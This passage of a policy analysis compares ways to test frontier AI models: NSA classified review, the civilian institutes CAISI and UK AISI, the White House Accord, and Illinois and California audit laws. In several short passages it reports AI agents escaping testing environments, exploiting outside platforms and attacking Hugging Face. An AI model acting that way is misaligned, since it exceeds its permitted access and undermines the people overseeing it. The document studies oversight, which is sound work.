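On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through its maker's servers, running a copy inside a government environment, or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. The publication did not take his remarks as proof that the program was fully running.

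The NSA's public work on AI has since taken other forms. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the NSA, CAISI and CISA published on 16 October for companies whose AI agents break out of their controls during training or testing. By then the NSA's AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the NSA warned in early December that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the danger was not immediate and widespread.

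The warning shows that the NSA follows what the companies are doing and can tell the country about it. Nothing in it suggests that the NSA learned of the discoveries by testing a model under the framework. The public record does not show which models the agency has designated, if any, or whether it has found anything a developer missed.

Cairncross, who carried out the order, lost his job in November. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him. A person familiar with the change told The Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

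### How much needs to be secret

The White House keeps several different things secret, and the reasons for doing so are much better for some than for others.

| | Status | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | What American intelligence knows about its methods |
| Threshold | Classified, shared "as appropriate" | How capable a model must be to worry the NSA |
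| Results for each model | Shared "as appropriate" | Which model to steal or rent, and for which targets |
| Procedures of the framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Probably little |
| Companies taking part | Undisclosed as of late August | Which models the government may have examined |

There are strong reasons to keep the test tasks secret. As the router example shows, a task can reveal the intelligence it was based on. Developers could also train their models on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores.

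Hiding the results has a more limited benefit. Developers announce which models are the most capable, so an enemy doesn't need to learn this from the NSA. In September, for example, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. An enemy would learn much more from a detailed result, such as which industrial control systems a model can break into. The NSA could keep such details secret and still publish a general finding.

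Semafor's columnist argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start, which is useful for both attack and defense and which it would want to keep private anyway. He acknowledges the objection that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods, but replies that AI testing is far less mature, so the government has little to hide yet, and that nobody expects it to certify a model as safe. This is a fair answer to people who want a certificate, but it is less help to a hospital deciding whether to replace its old equipment this year or next.

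The White House has given hardly any reason for withholding the procedures. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said only that the White House was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. This does not explain how publication would do harm. Secrecy could also weaken the program, which is voluntary, by putting developers off. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that companies the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the program. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency for secret tests.

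### Attack and defense in one agency

The NSA knows how states break into networks partly because it does so itself. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's force for cyber operations. Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for both posts, promised the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) that he would "maintain a strategic balance between the distinct roles".

The agency already uses Mythos experimentally, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. It uses the model to test the defenses of American military networks, and evaluates how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

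An agency that both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones may not want to pass on everything it finds. Suppose a model under test finds an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals and Chinese ministries both use. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the hospitals become safer, but the NSA loses a way into the ministries.

The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The NSA takes part, along with CISA and private companies, which have more reason than the NSA to want flaws fixed. However, section 3 does not require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws that turn up in its tests.

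The NSA is also a customer of the companies whose models it tests. In NSPM-11, Trump told national-security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", so the NSA has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. The companies may wonder what else the NSA will do with a model they lend it. The order provides for limits on use and disclosure but leaves the terms to be worked out.

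Anthropic has particular reason to worry because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift some restrictions on military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA kept using Mythos under exceptions agreed with Anthropic, so the two sides can evidently work together during a lawsuit, but a civilian agency would have been an easier partner.

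The NSA's expertise is still useful despite its conflict of interest. Testers who have broken into well-defended networks will probably get more out of a model than testers who have only read about such attacks, and will better recognize which of its skills are new. The conflict mainly affects what happens to the results, so it is a stronger argument for letting someone else see them than for keeping the NSA out of the testing.

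### Who checks the NSA

The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that no outside party with the right expertise can catch the agency's mistakes.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings, technical staff, and experience working with the agencies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted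 partners, because early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company and nobody outside knows how to qualify.

A second team of assessors with security clearances would be most useful for catching dangerous models that the NSA wrongly passes over. Such a model would get no special review, and with a classified benchmark hardly anyone would be able to notice the mistake. The second team could find it by running its own tests. Wrongly designating a model is less serious, because the developer gets a request it can refuse. That could change over time, since Ropes & Gray warn that voluntary programs that most companies join tend to become expected practice.

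The proposal does less to address the NSA's mixed motives. The assessors would be independent of the developers but much less independent of the military, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Liu accepts that another layer of assessment takes time and money. To finish within 30 days, the assessors would probably have to work alongside the NSA instead of checking its results afterwards.

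Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, discusses NSPM-11 in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz. He approves of the security agencies building their own ways to test the AI they use, but he wants Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into law and pay for independent evaluation.

### Gaps in coverage and money

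The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (9 July 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the program could miss a dangerous model. A large developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

Cairncross defended the voluntary approach on 4 August at Black Hat, a cybersecurity conference. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the official process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. On 1 October he again warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry to counter China, according to Starks's *National cyber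 director* (2026).

The concern about speed is reasonable. Even OpenAI's safety framework fell behind its models, and a company can change its rules much faster than a government can. But the concern applies only to rules that set technical details. A law could require developers to submit their models and leave the NSA free to update its benchmark every week. A flexible structure also doesn't have to be run by a security agency, since CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary and flexible too.

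The exclusion of open-weight models is hard to reconcile with a concern about adversaries, since anyone can download these models and remove their safeguards. The NSA can also download and test them after release, but it loses the month of warning. That warning matters more for open-weight models than for others because the developer cannot withdraw them once they are released. In October Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the president's Super Intelligence Force, warned that people could use open models for "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

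Models that a company keeps for its own use are another gap. The government's 30-day period depends on a planned release, so it doesn't apply to them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants developers to disclose any system that reaches the level of the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. An unreleased model can still do harm, for instance if someone steals it. The labs' security is at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level scale, according to a Financial Times report that Daily Sabah relayed and Reuters could not verify. Government storage might well be safer, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also attract attackers.

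A lack of money could limit the agencies' ability to act on what they find. The order came with no new funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. CISA, which has to get warnings and repairs to civilian networks, faced proposed cuts to its budget and staff in November. In April it did not have access to Mythos, although the NSA and CAISI did, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

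By November, patches for AI-discovered flaws had caused outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, according to the Wall Street Journal report on Cairncross's departure. Trump had created the clearinghouse to prioritize patches and coordinate their distribution. The outages show that even a government that finds flaws first can struggle to fix them safely. They do not prove that the clearinghouse failed, because attacks through the unpatched flaws might have been worse.

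## The case for testing by a civilian government institute

Most of the engineers who patch software at banks and airlines lack security clearances, so they cannot read the results of a classified test. A civilian institute can publish its results, which is one reason some AI companies, researchers and members of Congress from both parties want CAISI to keep a leading role in the government's testing.

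OpenAI, one of CAISI's most prominent supporters, called for the center to get more resources and responsibilities in the week Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for the science of evaluation.

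### What a civilian tester can offer

CAISI neither spies nor regulates, so its supporters expect companies to share more with it than with agencies that do. A company might hesitate to lend an unreleased model to the NSA, which breaks into networks, or to a regulator, which could use the results as evidence for a ban. Developers do frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. But the NSA has Mythos too, and nobody has published a comparison of what companies give each agency.

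Companies may also like CAISI because it is weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. A company that can choose its examiner has some reason to choose one that can't fail it, so OpenAI's praise is weaker evidence than praise from someone with no product to release.

CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, does regulate. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the restrictions began. Transformer concluded that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision, but an outside developer could easily suspect otherwise.

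Another argument for a civilian body is that it can recruit researchers more easily, since they build careers on published work and classified jobs rarely let them publish. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

A single civilian contact should also spare developers separate requests from the NSA, the Energy Department and others. NIST's official page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact", responsible for coordinating with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Cleared experts from those agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, so a civilian institute can lead and still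 draw on their knowledge. But the arrangement works only if the other agencies use it, and the executive order gave developers a second contact for the most capable hacking models.

Cooper adds that a strong CAISI would make it easier to work with other countries. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one week after its release. Two intelligence services could have tested the model together, but they would have been much less likely to publish the result.

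### The argument for open results

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that CAISI should resume publishing its research on frontier AI models in a June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote that open findings help later researchers and private testing groups, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

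Publication also lets outsiders check the testers' work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so another laboratory can run the same 41 tasks. The institutes warned that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than usual because it came from that benchmark alone.

They also gave the counts for a simulated attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models managed 7 and 6. These counts let readers work out whether the gap might be luck, which they could not do if told only that Kimi K3 did worse than the leaders. If Kimi K3 and the best model were equally good, then given 8 successes in their 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. For the second-best model the figure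 is about 6 percent, so that comparison is less secure.

A group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand made a commercial argument for openness in August. The government had just restricted Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box U.S. Government process" could suddenly cut off American ones, MeriTalk reported. They objected to the restrictions rather than to unpublished test results, but customers could more easily predict such restrictions if they saw the evidence behind them.

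Publishing results may conflict with the trust that the rest of the case depends on. A company that lends its model voluntarily can stop if the tester publishes something embarrassing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but in early June NIST's list of CAISI's work included reports on only a handful of models. The models were Chinese, except in two pre-release tests run jointly with the British institute before CAISI got its name in 2025. CAISI can download open-weight Chinese models without anyone's permission, so it loses no access by criticizing them.

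CAISI's reports on Chinese models disclose more about its methods than NDTV suggested in July, when it complained that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, runs to 21 pages, with appendices on the methods. The complaint is much fairer for American models, because CAISI kept most of those results private even before it was told to stop publishing.

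### The British institute

UK AISI makes a stronger case for civilian testing than CAISI does. It has far more money, though estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

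UK AISI has no legal power to demand models, but developers give it access before launch. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's work, since it could have reported problems that the companies did not publish. Still, a system card is one of the few places where the public can see what a government tester contributed.

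UK AISI also publishes its own findings. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, it explains that it tests specific hacking skills at four levels of difficulty and uses simulated networks to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It also explains that it chose particular open-weight models because they were candidates for the most capable at hacking when they came out.

The institute works closely with the security services. One of its partners is the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organizations defend their networks and is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. The intelligence services get access to Mythos through the institute, which is roughly the arrangement CAISI's supporters want in the United States.

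UK AISI owes this position to political support that could disappear. Kyle did not need the institute's agreement when he renamed it and told it to stop working on bias. A less friendly minister could cut its budget or tell it to publish less. So far, ministers have mostly wanted it to succeed, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

### CAISI in 2026

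CAISI's mandate was already partly commercial at the start of 2026. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas: AI adoption in the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The list did not include finding out how American models could help an attacker, except perhaps as part of secure deployment.

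In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the center's director, but he was out within days. The White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, but does not explain why. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign and that some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, which is closer to the Post's account.

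If the Post is right, the decision was bad for recruitment as well as for independence, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a company that makes them. Chris Fall, who got the job instead, ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

According to Hindustan Times, White House officials told CAISI in May to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while the officials finished the executive order. NIST's list from early June does not include the announcement. Nobody reported that the agreements had ended.

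In June, about a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The center continued to test models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was only partial. CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have exempted foreign models or meant the instruction to cover only American ones. In October CAISI also joined the NSA and CISA in publishing the advice on AI agents that break out of their controls.

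Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. That month the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

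On 3 August, Gillibrand's group of senators wrote to six senior officials, including Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, to ask for the administration's "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models" (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment*, 2026). Ten days later Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick about CAISI. Khanna (2026) requested an explanation by 1 September of why the administration had removed two directors, withdrawn the notice of the agreements and blocked the reports.

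Khanna's claim about the directors goes beyond the evidence, because Commerce disputes that anyone forced Fall out. His point about China was stronger. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda and, as appropriate, publish the results. Khanna cited reports that these results had disappeared from its latest evaluations. Withholding them seems unlikely to protect an American secret.

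By then the White House had finished the testing framework, which weakened the original reason for the halt. In late November, the center's NIST page still listed the July report on GLM-5.2 under news.

The renaming in the autumn is probably weak evidence about CAISI's standing. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Trump also had the Pentagon's AI office renamed. Experts had to ask that office, like CAISI, to share more with the public. On paper, CAISI kept its main jobs.

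In November, two former officials speaking anonymously told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not identify. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. Such an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to know who decides what CAISI tests and whether anyone sees the results.

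### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organizations.

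Trump gave the Force no stated role in testing models. It also has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot by itself require a company to hand over a model. Its leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could influence testing through them. None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, so CAISI has no obvious representative in the group that now coordinates the government's contact with its main partners.

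Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael shows the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy. He worries that this approach overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A stronger CAISI would only partly address his concern, because Lutnick had already focused its work on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

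### Independence and influence

Nobody has shown that an official changed one of CAISI's findings, but officials didn't need to, since they could remove its director and tell it not to publish. A civilian institute can therefore do honest science and still fail to inform the public. Even without interference, CAISI's small budget forces it to choose which models and dangers to test. The NSA would not necessarily do better, because a security agency answers to the same president and publishes less.

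Some people told the Associated Press that the move towards the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because CAISI did not have much influence at a distance. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, while other officials argued over the terms. A tester whom the president's staff knew and trusted might have had more say.

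A testing institute can be close to the head of government and still publish, as UK AISI does now that it sits in the department that supports the prime minister. The White House, however, has so far used its influence over CAISI mainly to restrict what CAISI publishes. The administration has also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic. If CAISI's staff answered to the White House and found an Anthropic model unusually dangerous, the company's customers would have reason to wonder whether politics had affected the result. They would have the same doubt about a favourable report on a company on good terms with the president.

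The promised money had not arrived by November, when the Associated Press still reported a budget of $10 million, though the new arrangement was too recent for this to prove much. The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would raise the center's funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to offer. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorized $100 million, slightly more than the British institute seems to get.

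The House bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, Defense or State, partly because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. But Energy and Defense have interests of their own, and the White House could give orders to any of the three. Writing the center into law would make it harder to abolish and might attract researchers who want a stable job. To prevent another halt like the one in June, Congress would also have to specify which results the center must publish, and by when.

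## The case for testing by developers and independent auditors

The White House could stop CAISI from publishing because CAISI is part of the government, but the White House has much less control over a company's own testers or a private auditor. Many people in the industry think developers should do most of the testing themselves. Other people don't trust companies to test their own models, but would rather have independent auditors do the checking than the state.

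### The developers' case

A developer can test a model while it is still in training. If engineers notice halfway through that the model has become good at writing malicious software, they can change the training data or start building a filter. A government tester who gets the finished model a month before release can report the problem, but the developer then has little time left to fix it. Developers also have the training records, know which tools help their models perform best, and can see how customers misused the previous version.

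The other part of the case is that government review could delay releases. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who welcomed the cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30, has warned that a government queue would slow American releases and help rivals. If an American company were six months ahead of a Chinese competitor and each of its models had to wait 90 days for review, its customers would get a model only three months before an equivalent Chinese one. The company could continue its research during the review and stay six months ahead in the laboratory, but it would lose three months of sales. Banks and hospitals that wanted the model to defend their networks would also have to wait three months longer for it.

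A small agency could make the wait much longer. If it could review only one model at a time and each review took 30 days, six companies that finished their models in the same week would wait between one and six months.

These are good arguments against a compulsory queue, but the United States doesn't have one. The 30-day review is voluntary and can overlap with a company's own checks. Companies also delay their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

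Leaving the verdict to the company is harder to defend. A developer decides how hard to look for a danger that could prevent a release. It also knows its own model much better than it knows foreign hackers, and it can't test a competitor's unreleased model. Developers also don't always have their tests under control. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents weaken the claim that developers need no outside check, although a government laboratory could also let a model escape.

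### The auditors' case

Supporters of independent auditors can point to financial auditing. A company prepares its own accounts, a private firm checks them, and the state sets the rules and punishes fraud without checking the accounts itself. An AI auditor could similarly read a company's confidential test records without the company having to give an intelligence agency access to its model. The White House could not dismiss the auditor's director, and a private firm could pay enough to hire people who might otherwise work for a developer.

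Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of California's legislature, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored an Illinois law similar to California's, thinks auditors who could do this work already exist. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, he pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms.

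Most current audit arrangements mainly require checking whether a company follows its procedures, which is familiar work for an accounting firm but different from testing whether a model can break into a power station.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

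1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
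4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The auditor judges whether the controls "are operating as intended", in the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A filter meant to catch only the crudest requests for help with a weapon can work as intended and still let a skilled attacker through.

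The four commitments do not specify who pays the auditor or what the auditor may see. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor to run different checks, which would make the results hard to compare.

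The Accord has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The Accord also commits Meta and xAI to the same steps as companies that had already promised outside evaluation.

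### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had made such a promise two weeks earlier. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead of receiving a finished model or a file of results. This could give outsiders some of the developers' advantages. They could do three things that the government's 30-day review doesn't cover: follow a model through training, ask engineers about a strange result on the day it appears, and examine models that the company uses internally and never releases.

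How much the evaluators learn will depend on the terms. An evaluator who works in the company's offices but has no access to the training records would learn little. One who can see everything but needs the company's permission to share findings could help the company a great deal while doing little for the public. Because both promises are voluntary, the companies can also change the terms, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

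In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of whether frontier AI companies should have to host an independent verification organization in their laboratories for regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

### Audits under state law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A developer counts as large if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

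The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, which requires it, among other things, to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. However, the company chooses its own capability thresholds. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel biological weapons, although it expected the model to speed up expert teams working on such weapons. An Illinois auditor could confirm that Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly without deciding whether the threshold was the right one.

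TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the audits for a related reason. Its representative told legislators that, without national standards, private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations." The criticism is fair, but it is an argument for writing standards, and audits might help show what those standards should cover.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect trade secrets or national security, the company can require the auditor to read the material on company premises and forbid notes or copies. The company pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

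Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Under the Senate's version, the company can black out passages for national security reasons, so the state's homeland security officials might not see the passages that concern them most. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report.

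The Senate's version partly makes up for this by requiring companies to send the agency, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives Illinois some information about models that the federal review misses.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is only 0.6 percent of that revenue. A published report of a serious failing could cost the company more than that in lost customers.

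California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Assembly Bill 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls meet state law. Newsom has since told officials to finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

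The law's text, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives auditors no right to see anything in particular, but it requires them to describe any important gaps in the information or access they had. This is useful because a reader can then tell whether a clean result was based on incomplete evidence. However, the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to show it to anyone else.

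| Arrangement | What the auditor may see | Who pays | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified; probably the company | A committee of the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | What the company agrees to show | Left to the company and the evaluator | Left to the company and the evaluator |
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials reasonably necessary, sometimes only on the premises | The company, whatever the result | The company in full; two state offices and the public with redactions |
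| California AB 1405 | What the company provides, with any gaps noted in the report | Normally the company | The company |

A second California law, Senate Bill 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors who have shown the state that they can assess AI risks. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, companies have a reason to use them because an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from a model. That could encourage companies to seek careful audits, or just the cheapest ones that might impress a court.

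On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended going much further, with the state setting baseline standards and independent testers examining models throughout training, development and use. The state could also order a dangerous model to shut down. If the legislature agrees, California's auditors would have to test models as well as review paperwork, and they could judge the results against a standard that the company didn't write. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so it would probably fight such a plan.

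### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client's money may be reluctant to upset the client. Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, told the local television station KERO that independence is about whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences, "not about who writes the check" (*California creates independent AI auditors*).

A company that pays for its own audit can usually penalize the auditor for a report it dislikes. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the company can still hire someone else the next year. Auditors also have very few potential clients. An auditor that worked for all six companies in the Accord, for equal fees, would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left.

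Auditors also have a reputation to protect. If an auditor approved a model that then caused a disaster, the auditor would be worth much less to every other client. But disasters are rare, so a careless auditor could collect fees for years before anyone found out.

The prospect of a job can compromise an auditor's independence, just as fees can. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join a developer afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

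Nonprofits can avoid some of these problems by refusing fees, but testing a frontier model uses a lot of computing power, and the developer controls the model. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Even an evaluator with no product to sell may therefore need help from the company it is investigating, though the free credits do not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

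One solution would be for companies to pay into a common fund while someone else chooses the auditors. Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. If the state used a similar charge to pay for audits and assigned the auditors itself, a company could not replace an auditor for being too strict. The auditors would depend more on the state, which some supporters of independent auditing want to avoid, but the state would have less reason than the company to want a flattering report.

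### Threats whose details are secret

More funding would not give private auditors access to secret intelligence, and without it an auditor can do everything correctly and still miss the most urgent danger. For example, the auditor might confirm that a company's filter blocks requests for help with every poison on a public list, while a terrorist group works on one that only an intelligence service knows about.

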